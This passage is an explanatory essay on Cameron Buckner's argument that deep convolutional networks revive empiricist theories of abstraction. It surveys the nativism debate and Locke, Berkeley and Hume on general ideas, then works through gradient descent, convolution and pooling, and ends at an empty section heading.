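# Deep learning as a revival of empiricist theories of abstraction

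## What empiricists and nativists disagree about, and where neural networks come in

Deep learning is a way of building computer systems that improve at a task by adjusting themselves to examples. Its successes, from recognising objects in photographs to playing Go and holding a conversation, have revived an old philosophical dispute about where the mind gets general ideas such as *cat*, *triangle* or *fairness*, each of which covers many particular things. *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023), is the fullest attempt to connect deep learning to this dispute. He argues that deep neural networks extract abstract categories from particular examples without having those categories programmed into them. This makes it more plausible that people, too, draw their abstract knowledge from experience, using general faculties such as memory and imagination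 rather than innate concepts.

Philosophers have argued about innate ideas since Plato. In one of his dialogues, Socrates leads an untaught slave to a theorem of geometry just by asking questions, and concludes that the slave already had the knowledge in him. Descartes held that the senses transmit only motions, so our abstract idea of a physical object must have another source. John Locke opened his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) by attacking the doctrine of innate ideas. Leibniz replied that the mind is less like a blank slate than a block of marble whose veins mark out the shape of Hercules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*, Locke's side prevailed until Noam Chomsky's work on language revived the dispute in the second half of the twentieth century. Plato, Descartes and Leibniz were also rationalists,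 who believed that reason can reach truths beyond experience. Nativism is a narrower thesis about what the mind starts with, and Chomsky's followers hold it without being rationalists in this sense.

### What both sides accept

Empiricists and nativists agree that something in the mind is innate. A child learns from what goes on around her and a rock does not, and she cannot have learned everything that explains the difference. In *In Defense of Nativism*, Margolis and Laurence therefore argue that the two sides disagree about the character of the acquisition base, their term for the psychological structures that a person has not learned and on which all her learning ultimately depends. Empiricists think the base is small and that the same few mechanisms operate in every domain, so that a child learns grammar with the same mechanisms that teach her that a hidden toy still exists. Nativists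 accept general mechanisms but add many special ones. Margolis and Laurence are nativists, but Buckner adopts their distinction too, so it is common ground.

Empiricism is the view that concepts come from experience, worked on by innate faculties that serve many domains. A faculty is a general capacity of the mind, such as memory or attention, as distinct from the ideas it works on. Nativism is the view that innate concepts or special-purpose learning systems play a key part in acquiring knowledge. Both views are theories of learning. A nativist about faces agrees that we learn to recognise new people, but holds that we do it with a system separate from the one that handles cups and cars. An empiricist can accept that adults have a separate system for faces, provided that it grew out of general mechanisms through experience, so specialisation in the adult brain can't settle the dispute by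 itself.

Much now depends on what "domain" means. Buckner explains it by the range of inputs to which a mechanism responds. On his account, an innate mechanism that only flies can trigger, and that only shoots out a tongue, is domain-specific, while an innate memory store that can record any experience is domain-general. Margolis and Laurence (2023) give a more exact account in *Making sense of domain specificity*. A domain is a subject matter, and a mechanism is specific to it if it accepts only that kind of input, processes input in a way suited only to that subject, or produces only that kind of output. A domain-general mechanism handles many subject matters and treats each as distinct. The size of a subject matter makes no difference, so a system that acquires only concepts of physical objects is just as domain-specific as one that acquires only concepts of tools. The number of operations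 a mechanism can perform doesn't matter either. The inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" is a single rigid operation, but it is domain-general because it works on subjects as different as physics and gossip.

### Why "blank slate" misleads

The comparison of the infant mind to a blank writing tablet goes back to Aristotle, and both supporters and critics of empiricism still use it. In 2017 a team at the AI company DeepMind described its Go program as a "tabula rasa" system, though the program had a built-in procedure for searching through possible moves. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, represents empiricism with a formula in which innate knowledge equals zero.

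Locke's blank slate lacked only ideas; he took it for granted that we are born with powers to receive, store, compare and combine them. Hume's Copy Principle, that every simple idea first derives from a corresponding impression, likewise concerns ideas and leaves open where the imagination comes from. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accused Hume of cheating because he assumed an innate imagination, but Buckner replies that Hume never accepted a rule against innate faculties. Buckner calls this moderate doctrine "origin empiricism" because it concerns only the origin of ideas, and he builds on it his own proposal, the DoGMA, for a mind made of several general-purpose modules.

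Even the behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour through conditioning alone, had to assume that the mind is not a blank slate at birth. W. V. Quine, a philosopher sympathetic to them, said that the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". B. F. Skinner assumed that babies babble and suckle without instruction, and that rewards then shape these behaviours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012) even describes behaviourism as opposed in doctrine to the idea of a blank slate.

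### From Fodor to Hume

Empiricist and nativist positions form a continuum, and most of those still defended are some distance from either extreme. For much of his career, Fodor was an extreme nativist. He held that nearly all our simple concepts are innate, including CARBURETOR and QUARK (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals). By this he meant that the mind starts with a stock of symbols, that the right experience triggers one of them, and that we then associate learned facts with it. He later retracted part of the claim.

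Chomsky's universal grammar is also strongly nativist, at least in its 1980s form. It consists of principles common to all human languages and parameters, which are like switches that a child sets by listening. One parameter fixes whether the main word of a phrase comes before or after the words that complete it. For example, the verb precedes its object in English and follows it in Japanese. Such a mechanism could acquire any human language but could not learn the rules of chess. Chomsky has since moved a long way towards empiricism. He has cut the language-specific endowment to perhaps one operation, Merge, which joins expressions into larger ones, and has allowed that Merge may be useful outside language too.

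Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, posits six innate systems of "core knowledge": for objects, places, numbers, the forms of things, agents and social beings. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment she published with Renée Baillargeon and Stanley Wasserman in 1985, which Cain describes in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*. Four-month-old infants watched a screen swing up and over through 180 degrees until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a block in its path. In one version the screen stopped against the hidden block, and in the other they secretly removed the block and the screen swung through the place where it should have been. The infants looked longer at the second, impossible event, as if they expected the unseen block to still be there, at an age when they had had little chance to learn this by handling things. Buckner answers that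 developmental psychologists still dispute the case for core knowledge, and that failures to replicate well-known infant studies are a reason for patience.

How the same theory is classified also depends on the definition of a domain. Buckner places Spelke towards the empiricist side, because OBJECT and NUMBER apply to far more things than DISEASE or KINSHIP. That sort of breadth is irrelevant by Margolis and Laurence's standard, and in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* (2024) they class the theory as clearly nativist (they say "rationalist", using the two words interchangeably). If they are right, an empiricist who borrowed a little core knowledge would have conceded more to nativism than Buckner's classification suggests.

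Locke and Hume come next. They accepted several innate faculties but no innate concepts, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz is their best-known recent heir. Radical behaviourists also opposed innate ideas, but they are outliers among empiricists because they banned all theorising about inner representations and faculties. Locke and Hume relied on both throughout, so refuting a behaviourist such as Skinner does not by itself refute Hume.

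General arguments have not settled where on this line the truth lies. Locke argued that since everyone admits we learn from experience, we should prefer the simpler theory that needs only experience. Cain points out that general considerations can also favour nativism, because the human body consists of specialised organs and spiders do not learn to spin webs, so a mind with hardly any specialised parts would be an exception in nature. Locke and Hume often asserted that the mind extracts some piece of abstract knowledge from experience but could not explain how, which left them open to the charge of appealing to magic. Buckner hopes that neural networks can supply the missing mechanism, and that researchers could then build some systems on nativist principles and others on empiricist ones and compare them.

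### How a neural network learns

A neural network is in effect a long formula with adjustable numbers. Its basic element, the unit, is loosely modelled on a nerve cell. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative total into zero. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output layer gives the answer, such as a score for "cat". Each hidden layer between them works on the outputs of the layer before it, and a network with many hidden layers is called *deep*. Without the simple function in each unit, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

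The weights start out random, so the network's answers are useless before training. In the simplest kind of training, supervised learning, people supply labelled examples, such as pictures marked as showing a cat or not. A *loss function* expresses the gap between the network's answer and the correct one as a single number, and *gradient descent* then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this number.

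One step by hand makes this concrete. Take a single unit with two inputs, 2 and 1, the brightness of two pixels on some scale. Its weights are 0.5 and −0.3, and to keep the arithmetic short it has no further function. Its output is

$$2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-0.3) = 0.7$$

The picture shows a cat, so the correct output is 1. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight as 2 × (output − target) × input, which comes to −1.2 for one weight and −0.6 for the other. The rule for the update is

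$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} - \text{step size} \times \text{slope}$$

With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.56 and −0.27. The same picture now yields 1.12 − 0.27 = 0.85, and the loss has dropped from 0.09 to 0.0225. The weight on the brighter pixel moved twice as far because its input is twice as large, so a small change in it alters the output twice as much. In a deep network, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the weights at once, working backwards from the output through the layers. Training repeats the weight update for a vast number of examples.

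A low loss on these examples proves little, since a large network might have memorised them. Researchers therefore keep some data, the *test set*, out of training and measure the network's performance on it. The test cases usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same kinds of things in the same proportions (the *training distribution*). Success on them shows that the network has generalised, though perhaps not very far.

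Labels don't have to come from people. When a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, the text supplies the right answer. Rothschild (2026) stresses in *The New Associationism* that much the same gradient-based training works for vision, language, image generation and games, given suitable targets. This generality is why networks matter to empiricists. The closest thing a network has to an acquisition base is what the designer fixes in advance, chiefly the wiring, the loss function and the training procedure, and none of these has to contain anything specific to cats or verbs.

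It still favours some solutions over others. Any finite set of examples fits many possible rules, so every learner needs an *inductive bias*, a preference for certain generalisations among those that fit equally well. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of language models as a guide to human language learning, argues that these models are domain-general despite their biases, because the biases do not restrict them to language. (Two of the critics, Rawski and Heinz, doubt that constraints on learning can be called domain-general or domain-specific at all.) However, a general algorithm is not enough to make a mind empiricist. As Margolis and Laurence note, a mechanism that used ordinary statistics would still be specific to faces if it were placed where it received only faces as input. If genes determined that placement, a nativist could claim the mechanism as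 support for nativism.

### Three claims to keep apart

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that instead of writing a program to simulate an adult mind, one might simulate a child's and then educate it. He presumed that the child's brain is like a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. The passage joins a guess about children to a plan for engineers, and the plan could be a good one even if the guess is wrong. Discussions of deep learning often make the same join and add the record of actual networks, so that three claims travel together:

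- Networks can learn abstractions from data.
- Human minds learn them in the same way.
- Engineers should build AI that way.

The sentence "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", a version of which appears in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), is ungrammatical. Parents do not explain why, yet children reliably learn to avoid such constructions. If a network with no built-in grammar, trained on ordinary text, learned to avoid them too, even with new verbs and in sentences unlike any it had seen, that would establish the claim about networks for this one rule. It would also refute any claim that no general-purpose learner could find the rule in such data. Computer scientists can gather the evidence needed by testing networks carefully on new cases and giving an honest account of what the designers built in.

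Showing that a network can learn this way would leave open whether children do. Language models typically train on vastly more words than a child hears, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats this need for data as evidence that they lack human-like inductive biases. Backpropagation also has no known counterpart in the brain. To get from "this is possible" to "this is how we do it", Buckner looks for a mechanism behind the behaviour that networks and brains share, with the same general kinds of components connected in the same general way. The evidence for that has to come from neuroscience and from studies of children and animals, and Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, considers it an open question whether the mechanisms are in fact alike. Rothschild, who is friendlier to this tradition than most, thinks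 that deep learning has all but destroyed the argument that simple, gradual learning is too weak to produce a mind like ours, but that it gives little support to the idea that most human learning is in fact domain-general. These views are compatible, and Buckner's thesis about people needs more than the defeat of that argument.

Advice to engineers should be judged by yet another kind of evidence, about which systems perform best, what they cost, and how they fail. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in a 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computing power outperform hand-coded knowledge in the long run. Marcus wants hybrids that combine networks with explicit rules. Neither recommendation follows from a theory of how children's minds develop. Even a committed nativist could side with Sutton, reasoning that evolution took millions of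 years to produce whatever is innate in a child, and that a network may recover it from data more easily than a programmer can write it down.

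## How Locke, Berkeley and Hume explained general ideas

Everything we experience is particular. Nobody has seen a triangle without a definite size and shape, yet we think about triangles in general and prove things about all of them. Locke, George Berkeley and David Hume each tried to explain how a mind that gets its ideas from experience can do this. Their explanations conflict, and each leaves a crucial step unexplained.

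### Locke on leaving out the differences

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, Locke observed that most words are general although all existing things are particular. He gave three reasons why we could not manage with proper names alone. No memory could hold a name for every bird and tree. Such names would be useless in conversation, since a listener who had never met a particular crow would not know what its name meant. And knowledge, though it starts from particular things, grows by sorting them into kinds. General words must therefore stand for something, and Locke held that they stand for general ideas.

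Locke traced general ideas back to infancy. A child first has ideas of particular people, and uses "Nurse" and "Mamma" as names for just those two. Later she notices that many other things resemble them in shape and other qualities, and she forms an idea that fits them all. Locke held that she adds nothing new. She takes her complex ideas of Peter, James, Mary and Jane, leaves out whatever is peculiar to each, and keeps what they have in common, which gives her the idea of *man*, meaning human being. If she then drops the human shape and keeps only a living body with sense and spontaneous motion, she has the idea of *animal*. By leaving out more, she reaches *body*, *substance* and finally *thing*. Each more general idea is part of the less general ones it came from.

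Locke treated single qualities in the same way. Someone who sees in chalk today the same colour they saw in milk yesterday can consider that colour apart from the time, the place and the chalk, and let it represent every other case under the name "whiteness". The abstract idea then serves as a pattern, so a thing counts as a horse if it matches the idea attached to the word "horse". Locke thought that people do this sorting themselves, but on the basis of similarities found in nature.

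Locke's theory became notorious because of a passage in which he attacked the view that our first knowledge consists of general maxims. He argued that a child knows a stranger is not her mother long before she has thought of the maxim that it is impossible for the same thing to be and not to be. To show that general ideas come late and take effort, he gave the example of the general idea of a triangle, which must be neither oblique nor right-angled, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". He added that it is "something imperfect, that cannot exist".

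In his *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, Mattey wonders why Locke's description of the general idea of a triangle departs from his earlier story about Peter and James, since an idea made by leaving out the differences should contain only what equilateral and scalene triangles share. Harris (1988), in *Locke's Triangles*, argues that the triangle passage is not a mistake, and that it is the only place where Locke saw what his views about simple ideas imply for abstraction.

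Whatever Locke had in mind, triangles are a hard case for his method. One can drop Peter's scar and keep the rest of him, because the scar is a separate part. But three triangles with angles of 60°, 60° and 60°; 90°, 45° and 45°; and 100°, 50° and 30° have no angle in common. A mind that kept only the angles it found in all three would keep none, and would have no triangle left. Each figure does have three angles *of some size or other*, but that is already a general feature, the kind that abstraction was supposed to produce.

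### Berkeley's objection

Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), reported that he had looked for abstract ideas in his own mind and found none. He could imagine a man with two heads, or a hand cut off from its body, but the hand always had some particular shape and colour. He granted that we can separate in thought things that could exist apart, such as the hand and the body, but denied that we can separate things that could not, such as a motion and its speed. He ridiculed the idea that two children cannot chat about their sugar-plums and rattles until they have "tacked together numberless inconsistencies". Harris notes that Henry Lee had largely anticipated this criticism of Locke in 1702.

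The objection can be set out in steps:

1. Every idea is fully determinate. An idea of a triangle, for example, has sides of definite lengths and angles of definite sizes.
2. Locke's general triangle would have to be equilateral, isosceles and scalene all at once, or else none of them.
3. If it were all of them, it would have incompatible properties, which nothing can have.
4. If it were none of them, it would lack properties that, by the first premise, every idea of a triangle has.
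5. So there is no such idea.

A defender of Locke can give up "all" with little loss and keep "none", so the argument depends on its first premise. Hume, who ranked Berkeley's view among the most valuable discoveries of recent years, tried to put that premise beyond doubt with three arguments in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739).

Hume first argued that we can separate two things in thought only if they are different. The exact length of a line is not different from the line, so we cannot think of a line without an exact length. His second argument used the Copy Principle, which says that ideas are fainter copies of what we have sensed. (He allowed one exception, a shade of blue that a person has never seen.) Whatever we see has a definite size and colour, so our ideas must be equally definite. Third, he held that we can form no clear idea of what is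 impossible, and a triangle with no precise proportions could not exist in nature. Ott, in *The Cartesian Context of Berkeley's Attack on Abstraction*, takes a version of this third argument to be Berkeley's main one and counts Descartes among its targets.

Locke would probably not have accepted that thought. As Baxter (1997) points out in *Abstraction, Inseparability, and Identity*, Locke's theory is that we conceive separately things that cannot exist separately, so anyone who assumes that we cannot do this has assumed what was in dispute.

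### Must an idea of a triangle be triangular?

Hume's argument about copying treats ideas as something like faint pictures. Baxter identifies a more basic assumption behind it, that an idea represents a thing by resembling it, so that an idea of a triangle is itself triangular. If the assumption is right, the first premise follows, because everything triangular has definite angles. Locke accepted the assumption for shape and size but rejected it for colours and tastes, and he described diagrams on paper as copies of the ideas in the mind.

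As a claim about representation in general, however, it is false. The sentence "the figure has three straight sides" represents a triangle without being triangular, and it leaves the lengths of the sides open without itself having an indeterminate length. If ideas resemble sentences in this respect, an idea can be "none of these" without contradiction. Some critics of Berkeley reply instead that even images can be indeterminate, and it seems possible to picture a crowd without picturing a definite number of people. This helps Locke less, because it is much harder to picture a triangle with no definite proportions.

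Another defence of Locke does not dispute that ideas are images. Scholars including Kenneth Winkler and Michael Ayers take him to mean by abstraction only selective attention, or partial consideration. On their reading, someone who thinks about triangles in general has an idea of a particular triangle and attends to its having three sides, ignoring how long they are. Berkeley conceded that one may consider a figure "merely as triangular", so on this reading he and Locke hardly disagree.

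Winkler and Ayers read Locke as treating abstraction as selective attention. This reading is charitable, but the text does not clearly support it. Pearce (2019), in *Locke, Arnauld, and Abstract Ideas*, reports that they were responding to the obvious problems of the traditional interpretation. He argues that for Locke selective attention is only part of a process that constructs a new kind of idea. Locke's wording gives this some support, since he wrote that we get from *man* and *horse* to *animal* by "making a new distinct complex idea".

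Baxter thinks Locke's account fails even if by abstraction he meant attention. Baxter relies on a principle he finds in Hume, that inseparable things are identical. If a line and its exact length are identical, then to think of the line without its length is to think of something while not thinking of it, which is a contradiction. But a person can think of Venus as the morning star without thinking of it as the evening star, although they are the same planet. Baxter's argument works only if identity rules out even two ways of thinking about one thing, which is much harder to believe.

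Partial consideration probably lets Locke escape the charge of contradiction, but the term only names an ability. It does not explain how a mind that has met only particular triangles picks out their three-sidedness and ignores their other features.

### How a particular idea does general work

Berkeley accepted that there are general ideas and denied only that they are abstract. When a geometer draws a black line an inch long and shows how to cut it in half, the line on the paper is particular, but it stands for all lines. In the same way, a particular idea becomes general when we use it to represent other ideas of the same sort.

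A property of one triangle may not belong to others, so Berkeley had to explain how a proof about one could apply to all. His example was a proof that the angles of an isosceles right-angled triangle add up to two right angles. In the usual proof, we draw a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side and show that the three angles fit together along that line. This doesn't rely on one angle being a right angle or two sides being equal, so the same proof works for every triangle.

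This is a good account of proof, and geometers do reason this way. But it depends on checking which features a proof mentions, so it does not extend to most of what we know about cats and chairs, which we have not proved. Hume's theory was meant to cover those cases as well.

Hume began from a dilemma. The idea of a man has to represent men of every size and quality. Either it represents all possible sizes at once, which seems to need an infinite mind, or it represents no particular size. Most philosophers had chosen the second option. Hume, having argued that such an idea is impossible, defended a modest version of the first, which works as follows:

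1. We find a resemblance among objects that we often meet, and we apply the same name to all of them despite their differences.
2. Repetition turns this into a custom, or habit.
3. When we later hear the name, it brings to mind an idea of one of the objects, complete with all its particular details.
4. The name also reawakens the custom, which puts us in a state of readiness to call up the others. They are present "only in power".
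5. If our purpose requires another instance, the custom supplies it. We seldom run through them all.

Commentators call the instances that we are ready to recall the *revival set*, though the phrase is not Hume's. A thought is general because of this set, not because of the image. An image of an equilateral triangle one inch high can serve for the words "figure", "regular figure", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle". The image is the same each time, and the four thoughts differ only in which other instances we are ready to recall.

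Hume's best evidence is the way we correct a false generalization. Suppose the word "triangle" brings an equilateral triangle to mind, and we assert that the three angles of a triangle are equal to each other. This is true of the image, whose angles are all 60 degrees. But Hume says that the scalene and isosceles triangles we had overlooked immediately "crowd in upon us", and we see that the claim is false, since a triangle with angles of 90, 45 and 45 degrees contradicts it. If we assert instead that the angles add up to 180 degrees, the same triangle comes to mind but doesn't contradict the claim.

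Failing to think of a counterexample proves little if we searched poorly. Hume admitted that the custom sometimes fails, mostly with complicated ideas, and said that such failures are a common source of bad reasoning. Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic*, uses Euclid's geometry to show how long they can last. For centuries everyone thought it a necessary truth that parallel lines never meet, but Bernhard Riemann conceived of a consistent geometry in which lines that start out parallel do meet.

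Hume also used comparison to explain partial consideration, which Locke's defenders take for granted. A globe of white marble gives us one impression, and we cannot separate its colour from its shape. When we then see a globe of black marble and a cube of white marble, we notice that the first globe resembles each of them in a different way. To think about its shape is to think of the whole white globe while attending to its resemblance to the black globe, and to think about its colour is to attend instead to its resemblance to the cube.

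Two ideas can resemble each other without sharing a part. Hume remarked in a later note that blue is more like green than like scarlet, though all three are simple and share no ingredient. If he is right, Locke's method cannot fully explain general ideas of colour, because a mind that removed the differences between blue and green would have nothing left to keep.

### Why Hume called the faculty magical

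Hume's theory requires the custom to select the right instance. When someone makes a false claim about angles, it must produce a scalene triangle rather than a red or very small one, which would belong equally to the revival set but wouldn't help refute the claim. Resemblance alone can't determine the selection, because everything in the set resembles the image already in mind, and the useful instance is one that differs from it in the respect that matters to the claim.

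Hume found it remarkable that the imagination runs "from one end of the universe to the other" to collect the ideas that belong to a subject. He suggested that only the collected ideas may be present to the mind, even though we seem to have all our ideas in view and pick out the suitable ones. He wrote that "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" collects them. This faculty is most perfect in geniuses, and no effort of human understanding can explain it.

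Hume did not think this was a defect only of his theory, because he believed nobody could explain the ultimate causes of mental actions. He offered analogies instead. A single word can bring back a whole poem we have memorized. We can reason correctly about a thousand without picturing a thousand things. If someone says that the weaker side in a war always resorts to conquest, when they should have said negotiation, we notice the absurdity immediately, without spelling out everything that "conquest" involves. These analogies make it credible that such habits exist, but they don't explain how the habits work. Hume admitted that his confidence rested mainly on his case against the rival theory, which he said left only his own.

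### Two problems

Buckner draws two problems from this history. The first, from Locke's triangle, is how a mind can form one general representation from exemplars (particular instances of a category) whose properties are inconsistent with each other. The second, from Hume's magical faculty, is how a mind that is thinking about a whole category produces suitable exemplars of it.

Locke and Hume each face the other's problem. To form the revival set, Hume's thinker must notice that a flat scalene triangle and a tall isosceles one belong together, which means solving something very like Locke's problem. Locke's child, once she has her general idea of a triangle, still has to think of particular triangles to test a claim about them. Locke's account also risks circularity, because the child knows what to leave out of her ideas of Peter and James only if she has already grouped them as people,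 which is what abstraction was meant to explain. Tillas (2014), in *How Do Ideas Become General in Their Signification?*, notes that critics since Berkeley have accused theories of this kind of circularity.

Berkeley and Hume both relied on words, but a mind that starts from patterns of light on the retina cannot yet use a definition of "triangle" to tell which features matter. Buckner points out that "line" and "angle" are themselves abstractions, and lines look very different from one case to the next.

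### Four accounts of abstraction

Buckner calls Locke's method *abstraction as subtraction* and Berkeley and Hume's *abstraction as representation*, labels he mostly takes from the philosopher Christopher Gauker. Subtraction addresses the first problem but fails when the exemplars have no common part to keep. Representation explains well how we reason once we have suitable exemplars, but not how we select them.

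*Abstraction as composition*, which Gauker also finds in Locke, builds complex ideas out of simpler ones. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou has suggested that three detectors for lines, linked to three detectors for the corners where they meet, could represent a triangle in general. Such a representation is not contradictory and needs no picture of a triangle without proportions. But each line detector must respond to lines of any length, and each corner detector to corners in any position. The detectors must therefore already be general, so Buckner concludes that composition does not solve the first problem on its own.

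The last account, *abstraction as invariance*, comes from mathematics. An invariant property is one that survives a whole family of changes. The number of things in a collection, for instance, stays the same in whatever order we count them. For triangles the relevant changes are the *affine transformations*, which stretch, rotate, slant and shift a figure. They move each point $(x, y)$ to a new point by the rule

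$$x' = ax + by + e, \qquad y' = cx + dy + f$$

where the letters from $a$ to $f$ are six numbers that we may choose. The corners of a target triangle have six coordinates between them, just enough to fix the six numbers, so some affine transformation turns any given triangle into any other. None turns a triangle into a square. Being a triangle is therefore exactly what survives, and this gives a precise sense to the thought that a general triangle is of no particular kind and yet covers every kind.

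No neat family of transformations turns a dining chair into a beanbag while keeping both apart from tables, and psychologists such as Eleanor Rosch have argued that everyday categories have blurred edges and no feature that all their members share. Recognition also doesn't require perfect invariance. We only need to represent cats as more like one another than like dogs. But a cat seen from the front may at first look more like a dog seen from the front than like the same cat seen from behind. Differences in position, size and pose cause this problem for many categories, and Buckner follows computer scientists in calling such differences nuisance variation.

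Buckner therefore proposes treating invariance as a matter of degree. In what he calls transformational abstraction, a mind re-represents its exemplars step by step, in formats that tolerate more and more nuisance variation, until the two views of the cat are closer to each other than to the dog. If the steps can also run in reverse, they lead from the category back to particular cats, a task for which Kant had invoked rules of synthesis. He cites the deep convolutional neural network as evidence that a physical system can do this.

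## How convolutional networks turn examples into categories

A convolutional network is a neural network, used mainly for images, that searches every part of its input for the same small patterns. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner argued that deep networks of this kind perform transformational abstraction. If he is right, they solve Locke's problem of how one representation can cover triangles with conflicting properties. Buckner added that the same steps, taken in reverse, would solve Hume's problem of how the mind produces suitable exemplars. He took the geometry behind both claims from neuroscientists who study how the brain recognises objects.

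### Similarity as distance

A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Pictures with similar numbers lie close together. A *similarity space* is any space where distance represents dissimilarity. Its dimensions can also be the firing rates of nerve cells or the outputs of the units in one layer of a network, so each layer has its own similarity space.

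When a cat turns its head, its picture changes and the corresponding point in pixel space moves. The points for all possible pictures of one cat, as its pose, position and size vary, form a curved surface called a *manifold*. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) examined two such manifolds by generating 14,400-pixel images of two model faces with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting. The manifolds were so curved and intertwined in pixel space that no flat boundary could separate them. Flat boundaries, or *hyperplanes*, matter because a single nerve cell or unit can compute one by adding up its weighted inputs and responding if the total passes a threshold.

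DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, compared tangled manifolds to sheets of paper crumpled into a ball. The sheets are close together but do not merge, so the signals from the eye already contain the information needed to tell one face from another, though in a form that is hard to use. On their account, a chain of visual areas ending in the inferior temporal cortex gradually flattens and separates the manifolds until a hyperplane can divide them. The process takes less than a fifth of a second.

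Images of just two pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), can show why categories are sometimes hard to separate. The images with an edge are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the uniform ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Plotted as points, these are the corners of a square, with each category at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the two categories. We can instead describe each image by two new numbers, right minus left and left minus right, replacing any negative result with zero. The edge images become (1, 0) and (0, 1), while both uniform images become (0, 0). A line now separates the categories, because the subtraction has removed overall brightness, which makes no difference to whether there is an edge.

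Buckner extends this picture from single objects to categories. A *category manifold* is the region of a similarity space occupied by the exemplars of one category. This notion is looser because the views of a single chair form a continuous surface, but a dining chair and a beanbag need not lie on the same surface. A network that recognises chairs has to group such different exemplars together as well as adjust for changes in how each one looks from different sides.

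### Convolution, rectification and pooling

A *kernel* is a small grid of weights. The network places it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products. It then moves the kernel along by one pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. This is convolution, and the grid of results is a *feature map*. For an image $X$ and a 3-by-3 kernel $K$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the map is

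$$Y_{i,j} = \sum_{a=1}^{3}\sum_{b=1}^{3} K_{a,b}\, X_{i+a-1,\; j+b-1}$$

(Mathematicians flip the kernel before multiplying. The flip makes no practical difference here, because the network learns the weights.) The following kernel detects places where an image gets brighter from left to right:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Engineers used to design such kernels by hand. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that networks now mostly learn them from data.

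Suppose a dark image of 6 by 6 pixels has one bright column, the third from the left, so that every row reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. In its first position, the kernel covers columns 1 to 3. Its right-hand weights lie on the bright column and give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the other weights add 0. One step to the right, the kernel's zeros lie on the bright column and the result is 0. After another step, the negative weights lie on it and the result is −3. In the last position, the kernel no longer covers the bright column and the result is 0. Each row of the feature map therefore reads 3, 0, −3, 0. The 3 marks the left edge of the stripe, where the image gets brighter, and the −3 marks the right edge, where it gets darker.

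*Rectification* replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the row becomes 3, 0, 0, 0. The map now marks only left edges, and a different kernel can detect right edges.

*Max-pooling* then divides the map into blocks, here of 2 by 2, and keeps only the largest number in each. Since all the rows are alike, the 4-by-4 map shrinks to two rows of 3, 0. The table shows what happens to each row as the stripe moves to the right:

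| Bright column | After convolution | After rectification | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 0, −3, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 3, 0, −3 | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

Shifting the response from column 3 to column 4 leaves the pooled output unchanged because both columns are in the same block, but shifting it from column 4 to column 5 changes the output because column 5 is in the next block. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling*, a chapter of an online textbook, therefore calls pooling tolerant of small shifts but not strictly invariant to them.

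Pooling changes which images are most similar, as measured by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). In pixel space, the image with the stripe in column 3 is about 3.5 from the image with the stripe in column 4 but only about 2.4 from a completely dark image, so it is closer to an image with no stripe than to one with the same stripe moved by one pixel. After pooling, the two striped images are identical, and the dark image is about 4.2 from both. The image with the stripe in column 5 is still farther from them than the dark image is, at a distance of 6. If we pool once more, over the whole 2-by-2 map, all three striped images become the single number 3 and the dark image becomes 0, but the output no longer shows where the stripe was.

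Buckner proposes that pooling is the mechanism the classical empiricists lacked for leaving out irrelevant differences. His examples include differences of orientation as well as position. In one, a pooling unit takes input from detectors for vertical and horizontal lines and passes on the stronger response. Such a unit is possible, but a standard pooling layer works differently. As Dive into Deep Learning explains, it pools each feature map separately, so it never compares a map of vertical lines with a map of horizontal ones. Only the next convolution combines them, using learned weights. Standard pooling therefore makes the network slightly tolerant of changes in position, but most of its tolerance of changes in rotation, viewpoint and shape has to come from training.

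### Shared weights and many layers

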